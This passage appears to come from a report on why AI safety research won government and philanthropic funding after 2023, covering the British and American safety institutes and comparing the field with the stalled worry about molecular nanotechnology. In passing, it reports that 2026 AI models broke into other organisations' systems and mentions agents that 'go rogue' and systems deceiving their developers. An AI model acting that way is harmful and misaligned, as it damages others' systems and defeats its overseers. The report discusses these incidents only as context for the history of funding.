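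Donors had the most to do with the first programme. Dan Hendrycks announced it on a web forum and wrote that it had taken a year of negotiation with the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research. If so, the talks began months before ChatGPT came out. The programme is the only one in the table that ChatGPT can't have prompted, and it is one of the smallest.

The £59 million Safeguarded AI programme depended on a single specialist. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research, lets its programme directors choose their own subjects. One of them, David Dalrymple, came from a research post in AI safety at Oxford. He proposed that people should act on an AI system's plan for, say, running an electricity grid only after another program proves that the plan stays within agreed safety limits. If ARIA had hired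 someone else, the money would probably have gone to another field.

The European Union got its AI Office through the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, and included no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators added such rules later, and settled the strictest ones, for the most powerful models, a year after ChatGPT's release. Concern about AI in Brussels was already strong enough to produce a law, but it was mostly about discrimination and safety in everyday uses.

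In Canada, the institute's C$50 million was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, most of it for computing power.

### The British decision of 2023

Britain's taskforce was the first large sum, and ministers changed its purpose within two months.

| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Rishi Sunak's government publishes a plan for science and technology |
| 13 March | The government announces the taskforce in a review of foreign and defence policy |
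| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 24 April | The taskforce gets £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes the taskforce's chair |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

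At first, the £100 million was meant mainly to speed up Britain's own capability in the technology behind chatbots, rather than for safety. The UK government's press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, said the taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Sunak spoke of growth, better-paid jobs, healthcare and security. Ministers also wanted Britain to set the global standard for AI safety, but they mostly presented safety as a way to win public trust so that businesses would adopt AI. They did not mention extinction or machines escaping human control.

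The UK government first decided to spend £100 million on language models, and by June it had decided to spend much of that on research into their dangers. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said that the taskforce would lead "vital AI safety research".

ChatGPT is the best explanation for the first decision. Ministers named it in the April announcement, and a trade press report, UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*, linked the taskforce to growing awareness of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and to concerns about them. The government announced the taskforce a day before GPT-4's release, so GPT-4 can't have prompted it, but the model may have encouraged ministers to put £100 million into the taskforce.

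National prestige also came early enough to be a motive. In March, UK ministers promised in *Plan to forge a better Britain through science and technology unveiled* to make the country a science and technology superpower by 2030. But that plan covered all of science, so it explains why ministers wanted Britain to lead in something, not why they chose AI safety. One possible reason is that Britain couldn't outspend American companies on building models, while no country yet led in testing them. This is a guess, since ministers did not give that reason in either announcement.

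Sunak met the three company heads a month after the government announced the taskforce's funding, so the meeting can only have affected the later decision to hold a summit. Downing Street said they had discussed risks including existential threats. Sunak announced the summit two weeks after the meeting. The government had also been in contact with industry earlier, and the head of Faculty, a London AI company, praised the taskforce in the April release.

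The advisers are the hardest cause to classify. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, advised Sunak on the taskforce from April. That month Hogarth, an investor with a stake in Anthropic, published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Ministers presumably knew his views when they appointed him, so his appointment was partly a result of their interest in safety, though he then strengthened that interest through the people he hired.

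Participants' statements support parts of this account. In a speech before the summit, Sunak quoted the statement on extinction and said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He had evidently heard the argument and thought it respectable enough to repeat, but that doesn't prove it persuaded him, since politicians also quote experts to support what they already want to do. Hogarth wrote in September that when he arrived, the department had only one full-time researcher working on the most advanced AI. Neither man's remarks show who first suggested turning the taskforce towards safety. Cabinet papers might, but they normally stay closed for 20 years.

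The Downing Street meeting, the extinction statement and Hogarth's appointment all happened within 26 days, so their dates can't show which mattered most. Still, ChatGPT by itself had led the government to plan pilots in public services. The government turned to safety only after people who feared the technology had made their case in public and in private.

### The British institute's budget

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park on the risks of the most advanced AI. The summit set up no common fund, but world leaders there commissioned a scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British institute's staff help to run it.

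AI improved quickly over the next two years, but ministers planned no growth in the institute's budget. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported a settlement of £240 million in June 2025. DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology department, said this meant £60 million a year until 2029/30, slightly less than the £66 million for 2025/26, and would maintain current operations. By then ministers had renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

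The UK government's reasons had changed little since April 2023. When the institute opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000 each, the government said that tackling the risks of AI would raise public trust and so help businesses adopt it.

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. That October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute, raising its four-year settlement by half. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the package to those incidents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also provided £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue.

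The institute's planned budget stayed flat while AI steadily improved, and rose after accidents. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that a finance ministry responds more to visible trouble than to rising test scores. Industry also wanted the increase, and companies that sell AI gain when customers trust it. The trade body techUK says in its *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked for more money for the institute, and calls the result "a welcome win".

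techUK gives a larger total for the same Budget, more than £415 million for "AI security", but £165 million of that is for defence against disease, including work that uses AI to detect biological threats. Another £130 million is for defending computer systems, partly with AI tools. Within that total, only the institute's £120 million is clearly for studying the risks of AI itself. The unit for rogue agents, which techUK's list leaves out, brings this to £160 million.

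### American institutions without much money

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and gave agencies a long list of tasks. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told reporters that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. Reed's account suggests that presidents also get ideas from sources that donors and laboratories don't control.

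The American AI Safety Institute followed within days, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Only Congress, not an executive order, can appropriate money. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. Over that period, the president and the institute's name changed, and companies released models far more capable than GPT-4.

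In June 2025, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign rules. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to make the center permanent, said it had kept many of its functions. By November 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate on NIST's page of that name is almost the same as the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI".

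Most of what Washington did about AI safety in 2026 carried no money.

| 2026 | Step | Government money |
|---|---|---|
| January | Congress agrees on spending for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m for the center, the same as before |
| 2 June | Trump's executive order on testing new models voluntarily | No new money |
| June | A House committee approves Obernolte's bill to make the center permanent | $20m a year if it becomes law |
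| 29 September | The White House accord with leading AI companies | None, and the companies' promises are voluntary |
| October | Trump sets up a Super Intelligence Force | None announced |
| November | House Republicans try to pass an AI bill before the new Congress | $100m a year for 2027–2029 if it becomes law |

MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* gives the January sum and lists $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. Obernolte told a hearing in July that the center would need about $100 million a year. He had proposed that amount in committee, then withdrawn the amendment. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported the same figure in the bill that Republicans hoped to pass by January. Such a bill normally only authorises spending, and Congress would still have to provide the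 money.

In November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. Some critics feared political interference, while others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring more money.

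Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House also removed the center's director, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he took over. It attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Ties to the field helped the center hire experts but were a liability with the White House.

Britain and the United States faced the same models and the same break-ins, but by the end of November British ministers had agreed to an extra £120 million and Congress had agreed to nothing. Part of the reason is constitutional, since a British government with a majority can pass its own Budget. But the center had political support in Washington, where a committee unanimously backed Obernolte's bill and Trump's own science adviser told Congress that the center could use more resources. AI progress was evidently not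 enough on its own to get governments to pay.

### Governments and donors compared

In 2023 British government funding briefly exceeded philanthropic funding. The taskforce had £100 million, or about $125 million, while the three largest recorded donors gave roughly $80 million to AI safety that year. This comparison overstates the government's contribution, because the taskforce had more than a year to spend the money and didn't spend all of it on safety.

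Since then donors have come to give far more than governments. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the extra £120 million into $161 million, and at that rate the British institute's budget for 2025/26 was about $89 million. With $10 million for the American center and about $7 million a year for the Canadian institute, the total is about $106 million. Philanthropists gave about $566 million in 2025, more than five times as much. The British increase of October 2026 is about the same size as one Coefficient Giving grant, the $160 million for Resolution. Resolution's head, Geoffrey Irving, had been the British institute's chief scientist, so donors were by then competing with governments for the same people.

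But the sums understate what governments contribute. A government can hold secret information and, if it passes the laws, oblige companies to cooperate. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in November, in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. The British institute gets results even without legal powers. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with discovering several weaknesses in their 2026 models, and credited the American center with none.

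### Why progress and specialists may both have been needed

The British case suggests a hypothesis that combines two of the three explanations, capability progress and money. AI progress made government funding possible, and a group of specialists whom donors and companies had already been paying was ready to use it. This is a narrower version of McAdam's theory of political opportunity, with the addition that earlier funding kept the group together until the opportunity came.

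If the hypothesis is right, specialists should have got little from governments without AI progress, and that is roughly what happened. Tallinn's Cambridge centre dated from 2012, and Open Philanthropy had given $55 million to a Georgetown technology centre before its launch in 2019, but neither Britain nor America opened an AI safety institute until after ChatGPT's release. Before then, specialists got only a little, through the National Science Foundation's programme, and only after a year of negotiation and by paying a quarter of the bill.

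If AI had advanced without safety specialists, governments would probably have spent money on other purposes. The April 2023 plan for the taskforce seems to fit this, since it would have put AI into public services. When Hogarth turned the taskforce towards safety, the department had one frontier researcher and the summit was four months away. His first progress report named partners including the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals (later METR), both of which donors had supported. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit that ARC Evals belonged to, as its head of AI safety.

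Critics call this a takeover. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico claimed in October 2023 that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI. This is about who was doing the work by then, and doesn't show that they had persuaded ministers to spend the money in April.

A later official report, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), gives a more mixed picture. It lists 33 writers besides Bengio. About ten worked at small specialist organisations such as Epoch AI, Forethought and Apollo Research, and about half at universities or academic institutes. The senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of predictions of catastrophe. Specialists were far more common among the writers than in the AI profession, but they were still a minority.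 The critics do have a point about subject matter, because the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, all of which the first edition had covered. Bengio and colleagues say the narrower scope complements a United Nations panel with a wider remit.

A weakness of the hypothesis is that Hogarth might have borrowed university researchers or staff from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, if he had found no specialists outside government. Transformer reports that a former GCHQ official has since served as the British institute's interim director. Recruiting that way would probably have taken longer, and the first tests might have focused more on hackers than on AI systems that deceive their developers. Counting the institute's first hundred staff by previous employer and funder would help test the hypothesis.

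The United States had the most capable models, most of the specialists and most of the donors, but its safety institute got $10 million a year. If progress and prepared specialists were enough, the institute should have been the richest in the world. Some politicians also had to want to fund safety work. Sunak wanted a summit and Narendra Modi's government later hosted one, while Trump's administration spent 2025 treating safety as a cover for regulation.

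That may change before anything else in American AI policy does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Whether they vote to give the center $100 million will be a fair test of how much public alarm increases government funding.

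## Why worry about nanotechnology never became a comparable field

American politicians gave their AI safety institute $10 million a year and gave far more to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) reports a federal nanotechnology budget of more than $1.5 billion for that year, but found no focused effort on the machines that first made nanotechnology famous.

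In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened people and all life on Earth. Worry about thinking machines became AI safety. Only a few small groups work on the danger from assemblers today, although that worry had a bestselling book and an institute more than a decade before AI safety had an institute. Any account of why AI safety grew should also explain why worry about assemblers stayed small.

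### Machines that build atom by atom

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide until the right ones react. Drexler proposed building things mechanically instead, with assemblers, machines far smaller than a cell. Each would hold a reactive molecule, move it to a chosen spot on the object being built, and let it bond there. Enough assemblers working together could make large objects with every atom in its planned place. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, recalls that Drexler's book promised pollution-free manufacturing, something close to immortality and the colonisation of the solar system.

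An assembler is itself an arrangement of atoms, so assemblers could build more assemblers. That would make them cheap but could also make them dangerous. Drexler imagined artificial bacteria that would spread like pollen, outcompete real ones and reduce the living world to dust within days. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

The speed comes from doubling. In *Nanosystems*, his technical book of 1992, Drexler calculated that molecular factories could double their own mass in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. If one gram of such machinery doubled every 10,000 seconds, 40 doublings would take 400,000 seconds, or about four and a half days, and produce

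2⁴⁰ grams ≈ 1.1 million tonnes.

Drexler's figure was for factories supplied with prepared materials. A replicator in the wild would have to find its own energy and raw materials, so it would probably be slower.

Open Philanthropy thought the deliberate use of nanotechnology to make weapons was a more pressing danger than an accident. A desktop "nanofactory" might make drones or uranium centrifuges from common materials and also copy itself, so a government or a terrorist group could arm very quickly.

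### From a book to a government programme

Drexler and Christine Peterson set up the Foresight Institute to prepare society for nanotechnology. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, its members discussed safety rules through the 1990s and settled on formal guidelines in 1999 and 2000. They had little quantitative analysis to work with. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, published in 2000, was by its own account a first effort to analyse the risks quantitatively, and it appeared 14 years after Drexler's *Engines of Creation*.

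The worry reached a much larger public in April 2000, when *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots share a dangerous ability to copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought these technologies would require only knowledge, which small groups could get.

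Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that their development was inevitable and that ethical guidelines and oversight were the better answer. People still have much the same argument about AI.

Joy's essay alarmed supporters of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal programme behind the $1.5 billion. The programme's best-known scientific champion, Richard Smalley of Rice University, had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He had read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and called it the "trigger event" for his own work in nanotechnology. But he thought the assemblers it described were impossible, and that talk of their dangers threatened public support for the research.

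### The quarrel between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley raised two objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would need many tiny fingers to hold all the atoms involved. Those fingers, made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them.

Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003, and the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange that December. He wrote that his designs had no such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, much as enzymes do in cells, and the atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held.

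Smalley focused on the enzymes. The ones he knew of work in water, so they can't build anything that water destroys. Living things make wood and bone but can't make steel or a silicon crystal. If the assembler worked in water, it could make little of what modern industry needs, and if it worked without water, Drexler would have to describe a kind of chemistry that nobody knew.

Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would repeatedly press the reactants together in the right orientation and keep unwanted molecules away. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer would choose another. Smalley answered that probably very few reactions would work this way.

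Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle their dispute. Open Philanthropy later interviewed five people who knew the subject, including Drexler, and none suggested that the exchange had been conclusive. In a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion but of none who would endorse Smalley's claim about water. Drexler was a party to the dispute, though, and other chemists may have stayed silent only because they weren't interested.

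Smalley ended by attacking the worry itself, telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston and had read the 30 best essays they had written beforehand on being a "nanogeek". Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

The Foresight Institute, which is hardly neutral, says that Smalley attacked the idea because he feared for government funding. But Smalley himself had written that a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" should not scare people away from nanotechnology and that the federal initiative should go forward. His motive doesn't make his chemistry wrong, but the scientist with the most authority to judge the danger also had a research programme to protect.

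### Why the field did not follow

A small group kept working on policy. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a nonprofit, wanted to design the technology to prevent runaway replication. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed a fairly large, self-contained and centrally controlled factory that people could use widely without releasing any replicators.

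In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler (2004) argued that machines that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering that a runaway replicator needs. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the runaway-replicator scenario "an obsolete distraction". He wished he had given it a less catchy name and had described desktop factories from the start instead of something that sounded like swarming bugs. He still thought that nations competing to build powerful weapons were a serious danger.

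That correction removed the most memorable argument for worrying about nanotechnology. The remaining danger also gave scientists little to study. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that nobody had a technical research agenda for making the technology safe, like those MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had proposed for AI. He didn't think large accidents were likely. Manufacturers could prevent some misuse by building factories designed not to make weapons, and preventing the rest was a matter for diplomats.

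Official reviews didn't help the field grow. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. They gave the idea only two pages, and one of their few sources was Drexler's exchange with Smalley. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee, which was reviewing the federal initiative at Congress's request, gave it four pages. The committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but thought nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient the machines would be. Its verdict was much more favorable than Smalley's, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

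But funding continued to go to other work. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) writes that the National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Drexler and set aside his ideas in favour of more feasible chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser dates the initiative's creation to 2003, but it was already holding conferences when Drexler wrote his open letter that year.

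Safety research did grow, but it dealt with a different danger. Manufacturers were making particles a few billionths of a metre across, and toxicologists wanted to know whether breathing them in or absorbing them was harmful. They can test these particles on cells in a dish, which is not possible with an assembler. Federal agencies came to spend tens of millions of dollars a year on research into the particles' safety, a small part of the initiative's budget but many times the entire income of the Foresight Institute, which took in $814,135 in 2013. The related Institute for Molecular Manufacturing took in $2,194.

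The position has changed little since. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, which uses the newer name for the technology, describes little effort to shape its development and relatively little investment in building it. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024) complained in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* that older, speculative papers still dominated the literature.

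### One funder looks at both worries

Open Philanthropy considered both worries at nearly the same time, which allows a closer comparison than the history of the two fields does. Holden Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI by early 2015, and that June his colleague Nick Beckstead published the organisation's review of nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy had the same money, the same interest in global catastrophes and many of the same advisers for both, but only AI became one of its main causes.

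Personal ties don't explain the choice, since they would probably have favored nanotechnology. Beckstead had worked with Drexler at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and the review relied heavily on Drexler's own views.

The reviewers gave several reasons for caution, including that scientists disagreed about whether the technology was feasible. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade with heavy investment, while the other three people interviewed thought it was further away. Most importantly, the interviewees believed that anyone watching the field closely would see the danger coming, unless a government built the technology in secret. A donor who expects that much warning can wait, but many people who worry about AI expect much less, and think that working out how to control it could take longer than building it.

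Money might still have changed the result. Richard Jones, a physicist who doubted parts of Drexler's programme, estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grant to Resolution alone was slightly larger. Nobody made a comparable investment in this field, so its small size can't show that money would have failed. Open Philanthropy's decision does show that a donor willing to fund work on speculative catastrophes still chose among them, and that it judged the evidence before making grants.

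### Muehlhauser's other fields

Muehlhauser compared nanotechnology with several other young fields to learn how a funder might build a field for AI risk. He paired nanotechnology with cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Cryonics began in the 1960s, and by 2015 companies had frozen only about 250 people.

Muehlhauser noticed that nanotechnology and cryonics had antagonized established scientists in the same way. Advocates wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and the press loved them. They were also dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject, who resented the attention the advocates got, sometimes wrongly believed it had brought in a lot of money, and worked to keep the newcomers out. In one cryonicist's account, which Muehlhauser warns may be biased, researchers who study the effects of cold on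 living tissue threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels.

Muehlhauser was very unsure whether any of this mattered. Perhaps both fields stayed small because reviving frozen people and building molecular assemblers looked unlikely to work. The order of events is also less clear-cut for nanotechnology, because Drexler published a technical paper on it in 1981, five years before his popular book.

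Bioethics was much more successful as a field. In the 1960s, heart transplants and research scandals raised moral questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, and foundations and federal agencies paid for research centres, fellowships and courses. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they could turn to the new bioethicists. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of medical schools did by 1984.

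Muehlhauser estimates that the early funders spent between $10 million and $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he says it is hard to know. The money seems to have amplified two advantages the field already had. Surgeons had made the problem visible, and the established profession had left the subject to others. Drexler had neither advantage, because nobody had built an assembler and chemists defended their subject.

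Muehlhauser chose these cases partly because they resembled AI risk and partly because good histories of them existed. The second criterion favors successful fields, which get more historians. He skimmed many of the sources and warns that his impressions may be wrong, especially outside bioethics. His study can suggest causes, but it can't show how often each one matters.

### The two worries side by side

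The table compares nanotechnology up to Open Philanthropy's 2015 review with AI safety after 2014, when it began to attract large donors.

| | Molecular nanotechnology, 1986–2015 | AI safety, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of argument | Feasibility in dispute; Drexler gave up runaway accidents as the main danger | Date and likelihood in dispute; advocates kept the central claim about loss of control |
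| Committed donors | Enough to keep a few small groups going | Tallinn and Musk, then Moskovitz and Tuna on a much larger scale |
| Visible capability | IBM's name spelled in single atoms, shapes folded from DNA | A Go champion's defeat, ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| Leading scientists | A Nobel laureate opposed, learned societies sceptical | Russell in support from 2014, Hinton and Bengio from 2023 |
| Commercial use | New materials, but no assemblers | The same kind of system that people worry about |
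| Advocates' conduct | Popular writing early, quarrels with chemists | Popular writing early, then a technical agenda with mainstream authors |

The two fields differ least in how their advocates behaved. Like nanotechnology's advocates, Yudkowsky and his readers wrote for the public before they had much technical work to show. If that were enough to ruin a field, AI safety should have failed too. Writing for the public first may only have delayed AI safety, because researchers at Google and OpenAI later restated the problem in terms their colleagues accepted. Drexler had tried something similar with *Nanosystems*, but the chemists whose support he needed weren't working on anything like an assembler.

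The commercial difference probably matters more than it first seems. As nanotechnology grew, people came to use the word for new materials that had little to do with assemblers. A better carbon nanotube gave the public no evidence about whether a nanofactory was possible. Smalley could therefore take part in the technology's success and still deny the danger, and he risked losing funding if people confused the two. In AI, the product and the feared system belonged to the same line of research, so each better chatbot made the old warnings easier to take seriously. AI researchers also had funding to protect, and some, such as LeCun, dismissed the danger. But the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, while no leader of the federal nanotechnology programme gave Drexler's warnings comparable support.

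The strength of the argument is the hardest row to judge. Both worries had a proof of concept in nature, because brains are intelligent and cells contain molecular machines that build copies of themselves. Both also relied on extrapolating far beyond existing technology. In 2006 an outsider could reasonably have thought Drexler's case was better developed, since he had written a technical book with many calculations and a national committee had found no specific error in them. The argument about AI looks much stronger today, partly because AI has improved. Anyone who explains the difference by the quality of the arguments has to separate what people could have judged in 2006 from what they learned later.

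### The same argument about AI before 2012

AI safety's own past is also a comparison case. By 2010 Yudkowsky's circle already had its central argument, an institute, a busy forum and rich supporters in Thiel and Tallinn. The idea also had famous defenders outside that circle. Joy's essay was as much about robots as about nanobots, and it quoted Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist who expected robots eventually to succeed us.

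Yet AI safety was still a tiny field and short of money. Nanotechnology was probably the better-known worry at the time. Michael Crichton had written a bestselling novel about swarming nanobots in 2002, and Smalley's pupils were deeply afraid of them. For about a decade, the small groups worried about AI and nanotechnology were in a similar position.

This comparison holds much more constant than the one with nanotechnology. The subject, the main advocates and most of the central argument were the same before and after 2012.

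But from 2012, neural networks began to beat older methods by wide margins at tasks such as recognising images. *Superintelligence*, Musk's gift and *Concrete Problems* followed between 2014 and 2016. Because all of this happened within about four years, the timing fits an explanation that credits any one of these for the field's growth.

The argument also changed somewhat, and Karnofsky found Bostrom's version clearer. A defender of the ideas explanation could therefore say that the period before 2012 shows only how an early, badly presented version fared. That may be true, but the early version had persuaded Tallinn, and most AI researchers were still doing other work in 2019, despite the later one.

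### Five differences and one result

The philosopher John Stuart Mill described an ideal comparison. If two cases are alike in everything except one factor, and only one case has the result, that factor is the cause or part of it. Nanotechnology and AI safety fall well short of this ideal. Even if we set aside the advocates' conduct, they differ in the other five rows of the table. Any one of those differences, or any combination of them, might explain the result, so the comparison is consistent with 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible explanations.

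The comparison with nanotechnology shows that a frightening argument, able advocates and wide publicity are not enough, even together, to build a field, and that a large government budget for a technology doesn't necessarily produce research on its worst imagined dangers. But the comparison can't show that any factor was necessary, because AI safety might have grown without that factor. It also provides little evidence about the effect of money, because nobody gave nanotechnology safety a large, steady budget.

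The five differences also depend on one another. Hinton joined the worried scientists after he saw what language models could do, and Karnofsky became willing to fund the work after he saw how scientists reacted to Bostrom. If scientists respond to what a technology can do and donors respond to scientists, the other differences may have followed from nanotechnology's lack of a working machine. But Karnofsky changed his mind well before any famous chatbot existed, so it may have been enough for a few people watching closely to see what AI could do, even if the public could not.

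The two cases aren't independent either. According to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, Drexler's more recent research has been on AI risk, at the same Oxford institute where Beckstead had worked. People who worry about catastrophic technologies are a fairly small group, and a student who might have joined Foresight in 1995 could have joined an alignment laboratory in 2020. AI safety may therefore have grown partly by drawing people away from nanotechnology.

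A better test would come if a laboratory built a working nanofactory, even a crude one. The argument about its dangers has been in print since 1986, with calculations since 1992, and it has had few donors and little support from leading scientists. If a large safety field then formed before any big donor arrived, that would be good evidence for the capability explanation. If only a few toxicologists and arms-control experts took an interest until someone funded the work, the money explanation would look much better than it does now.
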